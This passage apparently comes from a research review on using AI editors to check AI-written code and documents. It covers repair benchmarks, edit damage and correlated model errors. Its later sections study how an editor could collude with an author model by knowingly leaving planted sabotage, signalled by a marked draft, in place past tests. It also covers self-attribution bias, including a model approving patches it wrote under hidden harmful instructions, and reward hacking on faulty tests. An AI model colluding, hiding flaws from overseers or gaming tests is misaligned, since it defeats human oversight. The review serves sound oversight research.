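| System | Patches submitted | Correct | Accuracy | Also tried repairs without a triggering input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% | No |
| Atlantis (winner) | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | No |
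| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | No |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | No |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | Yes |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | Yes |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | Yes |

Overall, 99 of the 202 patches (49%) were correct. Artiphishell's perfect score is based on only eleven patches. A system that patches correctly 80% of the time would still get eleven out of eleven right about 9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws the system happened to patch.

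The more accurate systems used one or more of three checks. The first was to test a patch on several inputs that trigger the flaw instead of one. The second was fuzzing, which runs the patched program on many automatically generated inputs to look for new failures. Artiphishell, one of these systems, fuzzed each patch for five minutes. The third was to have a language model reconsider the patch, for example by asking it whether the patch fixed the cause of the flaw or could easily be bypassed.

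These checks did not guarantee accuracy, since FuzzingBrain also used fuzzing and several triggering inputs but scored low. Zhang and colleagues trace its low score, and RoboDuck's, to bursts of invalid patches on one or two tasks, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The three least accurate systems were also the only three that sometimes attempted repairs without a triggering input. With only seven systems, this may be coincidence, but an editor checking for sabotage would usually have to work without such an input.

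The scoring rules also gave teams little reason to hold back doubtful patches. If half of a system's submissions on a task were wrong, it lost only 6% of its score for that task. Even so, RoboDuck would have finished second without its penalties, because the scores were close. An overseer who installs patches automatically would need a much stronger penalty for wrong ones.

The contest didn't measure how often the systems would damage sound code. Its closest test was a set of 13 security alerts, five of them false, which the systems could confirm or dismiss. BugBuster judged all 13 and got ten right. Atlantis confirmed an alert only when it seemed to match a crash Atlantis had already produced, but it still confirmed two of the false ones.

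### Security tests and functional tests

A security repair needs a security test, which checks whether an attack still works, and functional tests, which check whether the program still does its job. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both to check repairs of 230 published vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. They gave ten language models and three agents the vulnerable code and one attempt at each repair.

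The best system, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped the attack in 61 cases. The program also passed its functional tests in 53 of those, or 23.0% of all the vulnerabilities. DeepSeek-V3's patches stopped the attack in 53 cases, but 12 of them failed the functional tests. Counting only stopped attacks would therefore have overstated DeepSeek-V3's success by more than a quarter.

Different models repaired different flaws. In total, 98 of the vulnerabilities were repaired by at least one model, but only five were repaired by every model. An overseer could therefore gain a lot from using several editors, but would need a way to pick out the good patches. Wei, Zeng and colleagues found language models unreliable for this, because they often missed syntax errors and were misled by patches that superficially resembled the correct one.

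Al-Maamari reported similarly low success in *Why LLMs Fail* (March 2026). One of Google's Gemini Flash models wrote 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities, using a single prompt and no tools. Only 24.8% of the patches removed the vulnerability and passed all the functional tests, while 51.4% did neither. Another 13.2% didn't compile.

The most dangerous patches were the 10.3% that passed every functional test but left the program open to attack. An overseer using only functional tests would have accepted 112 patches, of which 33 (29%) were still insecure. The model repaired 45% of infinite loops but none of the flaws caused by poor input checking. The figure for loops may be too high, because Al-Maamari judged the patches by running tests, and a patch that only limits the number of repetitions could pass them.

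Neither study represents current systems well. The models in PatchEval date from 2025, and Al-Maamari's model couldn't test a patch and try again.

### Results with newer models

Newer models repair far more flaws, but many of their patches still pass simple tests without being correct. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested three Claude models on 112 real bugs from 84 projects. The researchers checked whether each patch stopped the crash and also ran tests, unseen by the models, that the original developers had written for their own fixes.

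| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the project's existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

A bug in the programming language PHP shows what the new tests can catch. The function `range` makes a list from one value to another, and the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because `[]` is not a number or text. One possible patch raises an error unless both values are text. It stops the crash and passes the existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by treating `'0'` as a number. The developers' fix keeps this behaviour, and their new test checks for it.

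Developers' tests can also reflect design choices, so some of the patches that failed them may have been acceptable. But almost every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests were clearly too weak.

Le and colleagues also tested the model with access to the program that triggered the bug. For the 62 bugs in Go, this raised the share of crashes stopped from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of bugs for which the fix passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

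Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder test for newer models in *PatchBench*. They chose 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, each with a cause outside the functions named in the crash report. To prevent models from relying on memory, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. Memory was a concern because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older set of tasks closely matched the developers' published fixes.

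A successful patch had to stop the original crash and related crashes found by fuzzing. The patched program also had to pass its functional tests and give the same results on harmless inputs as a version repaired by hand. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| System | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all related crashes | Kept normal behaviour | Passed everything | Crash-stopping patches that failed another check |
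|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% | 39% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis, with both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 47% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% | 56% |

The crash test misses most of the improvement from one model to the next. When the agent OpenHands used GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5, the share of crashes stopped rose by only 2 percentage points, but the share of complete repairs rose by 16. Atlantis, the contest winner, did worse than three of the four general coding agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, despite having a larger budget. All eleven systems tested failed the same 67 tasks, and raising the spending limit up to fivefold helped very little.

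In one example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler sometimes arranged the arguments of a function call incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. An agent added a check where the program crashed but didn't fix the compiler. The reported crash stopped, but similar calls still crashed, and others could now run with the wrong arguments and return a wrong answer. For an overseer, a wrong answer can be worse than the original crash because it is harder to notice.

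Results on other tasks are better. According to *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, a survey from November 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of one set of published vulnerabilities. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights are public, fixed 80%. An organisation could run such an editor on its own machines, which is encouraging for oversight. The survey also rates patches from models available only to selected partners as expert level, a grade above those from publicly available models.

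### How human reviewers regard AI patches

Human review could catch some of the faulty patches that tests miss, but there is little evidence on how well it does so. Iannone and colleagues showed reviewers pairs of AI-written patches and falsely told them that a person had written one of each pair. Reviewers switched from their chosen patch to the other 17.2% of the time when told that AI had written their choice, and 6.5% of the time when told that a person had.

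The difference came entirely from the students. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, though the group is too small to rule out a modest bias. In more than 70% of their explanations after hearing the labels, participants didn't comment on who had written the patches.

The reasons people gave for their first choice may matter more for oversight. Students mentioned security in 49% of their explanations and professionals in 27%. Professionals more often mentioned how easy the code was to understand. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have assumed the patches were secure because they knew both had passed the relevant tests. Assuming this would be a mistake with many of the patches described above.

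Comments in the code also influenced people, with 82% of participants rating their influence on the choice at least 4 on a five-point scale. Good comments help a reviewer understand an edit, but an editor could also write reassuring comments on a bad edit. The experiment can't show whether reviewers would notice, because the researchers had checked beforehand that all the patches were sound.

### Flaws that do not cause a crash

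In nearly all these tests, the flaw makes a program crash, hang or fail a security test, and the editor usually starts with a description of the problem or an input that triggers it. A saboteur would have good reason to choose a flaw that causes none of these failures.

A few of the flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge imitated deliberate backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a program misbehave. Simple agents removed some obviously labelled backdoors by deleting the labelled code. Another backdoor's code was disguised, and neither the contest systems nor the simple agents produced a valid patch for it.

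Sabotage is also hard to repair in research code, where a program can run normally and still give a misleading result. In a 2026 benchmark of sabotaged research code, the best auditor's first proposed fix was right 42% of the time.

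## Measurements of the damage editors do to sound work

The repair tests above used programs that already had a flaw, so they couldn't measure how often an editor damages sound work. That requires sound drafts and a way to recognise damage that nobody planned.

### Edits that should cancel out

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of paired edits in which a model is asked to transform a document and then reverse the change. For example, a model might reorder the sections of a report, save the original order in a separate file, and then use that file to put the sections back. If both edits are correct, the document ends up as it began, so any difference from the original is damage.

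The documents come from 52 professional domains, including programming, crystallography and music notation. Most are 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also receives related files that it doesn't need. For each domain, a program compares the final document's content with the original's and scores it out of 100. Each of 19 models made 20 edits in a row, with no memory of the earlier ones.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 and GPT 5.4 71.5. Short tests can miss large differences between models. Four GPT models scored within 6 points of one another after two edits but were 22 points apart after 20.

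| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

All four models did worse with the tools, which let them run code and write files. In May, the team published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). It describes the benchmark as a stress test and the tool setup as simplified. Microsoft Research says production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and tools built for a particular kind of document.

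Python was an exception, with an average loss of less than 1% over the 20 edits. Models generally did better on code and other highly structured documents than on recipes or fiction. An editor's good record on Python is therefore weak evidence that it can safely edit a contract.

Editing damaged longer documents more. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits to documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Removing the irrelevant files raised the model's main score from 71.5 to 77.8. In a longer run, its score fell below 60 after 100 edits and was still falling. *DocOps* (2026), another document-editing benchmark, also found that performance fell as tasks grew longer and required models to preserve more of a file's structure.

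### Severe failures behind a small average

If every edit by Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept the same share *r* of the document's content, then *r*²⁰ would equal 0.809. The average loss per edit would be

1 − 0.809^(1/20) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. That sounds like steady wear, but most of the damage came from a few bad edits.

The Microsoft team counted a severe failure whenever a pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. Within 20 edits, 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one, compared with 49.7% of Claude 4.6 Opus's and 55.2% of GPT 5.4's. Gemini lost an average of 19.1 points per run. Severe failures caused about 16.5 of those points (86.3%), and smaller errors caused the rest. Gemini's runs with severe failures lost an average of roughly 43 points to them.

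Spot checks can easily miss damage like this. If severe failures were equally likely at every stage, an overseer who checked five of the ten pairs of edits in a Gemini run would see no severe failures almost 80% of the time.

The damage can also be hard to see in the document. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. Asking another model whether two versions still mean the same thing is an unreliable check. When GPT 5.4 did this for documents of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from the specialised programs. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked like the originals.

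The method can't show which edit in a pair caused the damage. It may also miss some damage, because models carried out only part of the instruction in about 17% of the steps the team examined, and a partial change is easier to reverse. But models are improving quickly. GPT 4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. The strongest models available now are newer than any in the test and would probably do better.

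### Small corrections

Many of the edits in DELEGATE-52 reorganise a whole document, for example by splitting it up or sorting its contents into categories. Models did much worse on these edits than on local changes, such as altering a piece of text. Correcting the `>` in the shop's discount function requires changing only one character, so the DELEGATE-52 scores probably overstate the damage an editor would do when making that correction.

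However, models often turn small corrections into large ones. Zhu and colleagues put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions. One bug needed a change to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Boundary and comparison mistakes, like the one in the discount function, were among the bugs that led to the most unnecessary editing.

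Reviewers examined whether 100 large repairs that had passed the tests were excessive. Of the repairs they could classify, 82% contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were reasonable alternatives.

Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess edit from 0.195 to 0.131 of the function's length. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. But every function in the experiment started with a bug, so the results measure unnecessary editing but not how often models break working code.

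### Code that became less secure with each revision

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which neither scanning tools nor expert reviewers had found a vulnerability. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times, feeding each version into the next round without human correction. They did this with four kinds of request, which produced 400 revised programs, and checked every version with scanning tools and by hand.

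The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The paper's abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but that can't be an increase over the original programs, which had no known vulnerabilities.

In a similar experiment, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, had GPT-4o revise 24 Python and Java programs for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, giving 96 chains of revisions. Semgrep, a tool that scans code for known patterns of vulnerability, found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains.

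| Request | Shukla and colleagues: distinct vulnerabilities in ten chains | Of these, critical | Chen, Bian and colleagues: chains with more vulnerabilities after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 37 | 38.2% |
| Improve the code in general | 67 | 14 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 | 28.6% |

Asking for better security gave the best results in both studies, but it still produced an average of almost four vulnerabilities per chain in the first. Shukla and colleagues found that GPT-4o often replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions or used outdated methods. It also added layers of protection that didn't work together properly. The 28.6% in the second study is about seven of 24 chains, but this count is approximate because the published percentages for the separate requests don't correspond to whole numbers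 of chains.

Newer models did better on a narrower measure that counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. By this measure, security worsened in 10.5% of GPT-5-Nano's chains, 6.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2% of DeepSeek-V3's. The average number of these vulnerabilities fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. However, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the code separately and found more reliability problems at the end than at the start in 42% to 53% of the chains, including unfinished functions and unreleased resources.

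A scanner can miss damage that consists of removing a safeguard. In one case, a request to simplify some code led the model to delete a function that validated what users typed. A simplified version of the change looks like this:

```
-  name = validate_user_input(name)
   db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

The remaining line queries the database safely, so Semgrep reported no problems, but the program no longer checks the name.

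Chen, Bian and colleagues designed their safeguard for this problem. Before each round, it lists the parts of the program that matter for security, such as validation functions and permission checks. It accepts a revision only if the tests pass, the scanner finds no new vulnerabilities, the change is within a size limit and the listed parts are still there. If a revision is rejected, the model gets an explanation and tries again. After too many failures, the program stays as it was. The table compares the safeguard with simpler checks, using GPT-5-Nano. "Hidden problems" are security problems that Claude Opus 4.5 found in its review.

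| Check after each round | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities, according to the scanner | Chains with more hidden problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full safeguard | 0% | 2.1% |

The researchers suggest that the scanner made matters worse by encouraging the model to attempt larger changes. But the percentages correspond to 20 of 96 chains with the scanner and 12 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full safeguard reduced the number to two, which is much less likely to be due to chance, but with it the model completed only 77% of the requested rounds.

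The safeguard relies on the starting code being sound. If an author model hid a flaw in a function whose name began with "validate", the safeguard would make that function harder for an editor to remove.

### Revision that removed more vulnerabilities than it added

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) found that revision made code more secure. Five open models with 8 to 34 billion parameters each wrote 1,404 programs in eight languages. A scanner checked each program for vulnerabilities, and the model then revised it over three rounds. In each round, the model received its earlier attempts, the scanner's findings and an instruction to prefer small changes.

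The average share of programs without a reported vulnerability rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. Of that 8.7-point gain, 6.0 points came in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third.

The study reports repairs and new vulnerabilities as shares of all programs, but the results for the best model, QwenCoder, give rough fix and breakage rates. At the start, 72.9% of its programs were secure and 27.1% had a vulnerability. In the first round, it repaired nearly 8% of all programs and made fewer than 1% insecure. That gives a fix rate of about 29% of the vulnerable programs and a breakage rate below 1.4% of the secure ones.

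By the third round, revision introduced vulnerabilities into about 1% to 2% of all programs. Together with QwenCoder's net gain, this implies that revision fixed roughly 15% to 21% of insecure programs and broke 1.2% to 2.4% of sound ones. The easy repairs had already been made, but revision could still break sound programs. Fixes still outnumbered new vulnerabilities because about 17% of the programs were insecure at the start of that round.

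These figures probably make the editor look better than it was. The scanner that provided the feedback also scored the results, so a change that merely avoided a suspicious pattern counted as a repair. The researchers also didn't test whether the revised programs still worked as intended.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the starting code explain much of the disagreement. Shukla and colleagues began with programs that had no known vulnerabilities, so revision could only do harm. In the study by Datta and colleagues, almost 30% of the programs were insecure at the start. The same editor could therefore look harmful in one experiment and useful in the other.

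The models also had different tasks. Datta and colleagues told the model which vulnerability the scanner had found, whereas requests to add features or improve performance did not prompt GPT-4o to check for damage from earlier rounds. In DELEGATE-52, each instruction is likewise written as if the current document were correct.

Repeated revision brings the share of flawed work towards the break-even point, *b*/(*f* + *b*). If the editor keeps finding and repairing its own mistakes, this point can be low. If it never repairs them, the fix rate *f* is zero and the break-even point is 1, so every document is eventually damaged. The long decline in DELEGATE-52 and the growing number of vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code are consistent with a fix rate close to zero for earlier damage.

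Chains of ten rounds also give an editor more chances to do harm than chains of three. But the number of rounds can't be the whole explanation, because Shukla and colleagues already found an average of about two vulnerabilities per program in the first rounds.

Datta and colleagues relied on a scanner that recognises known patterns, while Shukla and colleagues also reviewed the code by hand. A scanner alone would have missed the deleted validation function described above, so Datta and colleagues may have undercounted new vulnerabilities.

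The models also differed. No experiment ran the same model under both sets of conditions, so it is unknown how much that difference mattered.

### Direct estimates of the breakage rate

Estimating the damage directly requires counting the sound drafts an editor received and how many of them it made wrong. Zhang recorded both numbers for open models that revised their own answers without feedback. The table shows some of the results. The break-even point is the share of first answers that must be wrong before revising every answer raises accuracy.

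| Model and test | Fix rate | Breakage rate | Break-even point | First answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reading | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35.3% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B, school mathematics | 48.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, cause and effect | 26.5% | 3.4% | 11.4% | 35.8% |

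Llama 3.1 70B had a much higher fix rate than Olmo, but it was the only model in the table that lost accuracy by revising. It fixed 122 answers and broke 159, because many of its first answers were right. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 percentage points even though it broke almost a fifth of its correct answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test.

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 40.8% of its wrong answers to difficult questions and broke 7.5% of its right ones when using one correction method. With another, it fixed 47.1% and broke 4.5%. At these rates, the first method lowers accuracy if fewer than about 16% of the original answers are wrong, and the second if fewer than about 9% are.

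These estimates don't transfer directly to a separate editor working on long documents. The reading and cause-and-effect questions have only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. An editor can get a contract wrong in many more ways, so changing an error there may not fix it.

In DELEGATE-52, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents and 13.9% of GPT 5.4's had lost at least 10 points after one pair of edits. These breakage rates cover only severe damage from large transformations, and leave out smaller errors that could still matter. The counts from Shukla and colleagues show that sound code got worse, but not how many programs had at least one vulnerability after a single revision. The 28.6% from Chen, Bian and colleagues was measured after ten rounds, so it isn't the breakage rate of a single edit.

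The wording of the request can change how often an editor breaks correct answers. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of an instruction to reconsider their answers to yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral version did the least harm. As the instructions pushed harder for a switch, the number of right answers broken rose more than the number of wrong answers fixed. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines a similar problem in AI agents, which can damage correct work when someone falsely tells them it is wrong. An overseer should therefore avoid telling an editor that every draft contains a flaw.

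### How often to edit and when to stop

Datta and colleagues recommend one round of revision by default and further rounds only for programs that still have a known vulnerability. They would stop revising when the net gain is small or new vulnerabilities are almost as common as repairs.

QwenCoder's results suggest that the fix rate, the breakage rate and the share of flawed drafts can all change from one round to the next. An overseer who measures the editor only on first drafts may therefore run too many rounds of editing. A second round is hard to justify without a scanner or other independent evidence, because the editor has already had a chance to find the flaws it can recognise.

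Fewer rounds don't always make edits safer. In DELEGATE-52, edits that combined several operations were also harder than edits with only one, so packing every requested change into one revision could cause damage too. For small corrections, the editor can return only the lines it wants to change, and an ordinary program can insert them. This prevents accidental changes to the rest of the document, though the new lines may still be wrong. The overseer should also compare the latest version with the original draft, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

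In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies an edit only if the result exactly matches a previewed version. In 144 tests on documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, none of the faults they deliberately introduced reached the saved files. The system can stop an editor from changing more than the preview showed, but it doesn't check whether the previewed text is correct.

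An overseer can measure the breakage rate by giving the editor drafts that experts have already found to be sound. When flaws are rare, this takes many drafts. If 1% of an author's drafts are flawed and the editor fixes 60% of them, editing every draft helps only if the breakage rate is below about 0.6%. For the overseer to be 95% confident of that, the editor would need to handle about 500 sound drafts without breaking any.

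## Whether an editor would side with the author

An editor's average fix rate can hide a few flaws that the editor leaves in on purpose. Suppose an editor repairs 95% of ordinary flaws but never repairs sabotage. If one flawed draft in a thousand contains sabotage, the overall fix rate is still 94.9%. The overseer therefore needs to know why the editor misses flaws as well as how often.

### Three reasons why a flaw can survive

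An editor might return the shop's discount function unchanged, so that an order of exactly 100 still gets no discount, for several reasons. The editor and author may share a blind spot, such as a tendency to overlook boundary conditions. The editor may be lenient, meaning it could find this mistake in someone else's code but rates this function too highly because it just wrote it. Or it may be colluding with the author, having noticed the mistake and left it in place to further an aim they share.

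The shop sees the same unchanged file in every case. To tell the causes apart, it has to vary the conditions and see whether the editor's behaviour changes.

| Cause of the miss | Does the editor find the flaw in a new conversation? | In the original conversation, does it find an equally subtle flaw that serves no aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | No | No |
| Leniency toward its own work | Yes | No |
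| Collusion | Only if it no longer recognises the occasion | Yes |

The last column is hard to test because the overseer has to guess the aim. Most of the evidence is about overlapping mistakes and leniency, which researchers can measure in ordinary models. Tests that instruct a model to sabotage show what it is capable of, but not whether it would choose to do so on its own.

### What collusion requires

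Collusion requires a shared aim. Two copies of the same model are the obvious candidates, because they share whatever aims training gave them.

The editor must also be able to tell a deliberate flaw from an accidental one. If it can't, it has to leave many ordinary flaws in place too, and its fix rate will fall. The author could mark a draft, for example with an odd variable name. Two copies of the same model might not need a mark, since the editor could work out where it would have hidden a flaw itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) describes a related worry from earlier research, in which a model does not report a harmful action because it infers that another copy of itself took the action and that this is not a test.

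Finally, the result must get past every other check. A person who reads only the editor's changes can inspect a flaw the editor adds but will never see one it leaves in, because leaving it in changes nothing.

A more skilful editor is not necessarily safer. To repair the shop's rounding, an editor has to understand that rounding down loses a cent on some orders, and that a test using only round prices would not reveal this. An editor that understands this also knows how to introduce the error without failing the test. Training can develop both abilities together, as when Choi and colleagues trained one model to plant bugs and repair them. A weak editor is less able to hide or find a subtle flaw. An editor that scores high on repair tests is therefore more useful if it shares no aim with the author, but more dangerous if it does.

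### How much models' mistakes overlap

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a measure called CAPA that allows for this:

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions, and *E* is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but the idea is easier to see with single answers. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 49% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so *E* is 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, then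 κ = 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than unrelated mistakes would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions led to only slightly more overlap, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same link between accuracy and similar mistakes. In one of its data sets, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

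When a judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging, its scores can look like favouritism. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The link between similarity and score remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A judge can behave like this without recognising that a model is related to it, because it will accept a wrong answer from any model if it would have given that answer itself.

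For an overseer, the important number is how often two models miss the same thing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same fixed claims. If the two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

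Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors overlap completely, both accept 5%, ten times as many, although neither model has become less accurate. At a correlation of 0.36, which one analysis found typical of models from the same family, both accept 2.9%.

Adding more models helps less than one would expect from their number. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems in one mathematics set, or 5.2%. With so few problems, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. An overseer who measures only how often two models fail together may therefore underestimate how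 often a whole panel will.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of them true. In the shop's case, the claims might be that an order of exactly 100 gets the discount and that it doesn't. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. On four data sets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. The method can't detect errors where both models consistently give the same wrong answer, and a blind spot that an editor shares with the author would often produce errors of that kind.

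### How models treat their own mistakes

A model may be able to correct a mistake and still fail to correct it in its own answer. To measure this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Everything else stayed the same. The "self-correction blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

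Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. If a model with that score recovered from 60% of errors in a user's message, it would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own answer.

Much of this seems to come from training data. Typical training conversations contain polished answers, with few examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the error when prompted to reconsider. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, which included corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had small or even negative blind spots, so the 64.5% figure shouldn't be applied to the strongest current models.

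Those errors were planted, but Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They missed the rest wherever they appeared, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them. Leniency may therefore explain only a small share of the natural mistakes that a model misses in its own work.

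Khullar and colleagues examined judgements of finished work, which is closer to an editor's task. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on code and on actions taken with software tools. In one test, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and then rated its correctness in the same turn, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The researchers used the project's tests to determine whether the patch was correct.

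They scored the ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Wrongly ordered pairs, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 |
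| Next turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |

The models' ratings of their own patches rose more when the patches were wrong than when they were correct. In a different test, the model had written insecure patches by following harmful instructions hidden in the code. In one setting, self-attribution bias made it five times as likely to approve such a patch. In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking it itself. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

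Merely naming the author had little effect. In a new conversation, telling the model that it or another model had written the patch usually changed the average rating by no more than half a point out of 10. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied that the model had just written the code, and it was strongest when the model really had. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same layouts, its AUROC stayed at 0.99.

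This evidence points away from collusion, because a colluding model protecting its own work would have good reason to respond to being told it was the author. Khullar and colleagues also think the bias is unlikely to share a cause with collusion, though its consequences can be similar. They conclude that failures resembling collusion can occur without deliberate scheming, so finding one doesn't prove that a model is scheming. They tested short tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the bias in long projects with current models is unknown.

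### When one model's cheat is accepted

Models can also pick up bad practices from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments, run in November 2026, with programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

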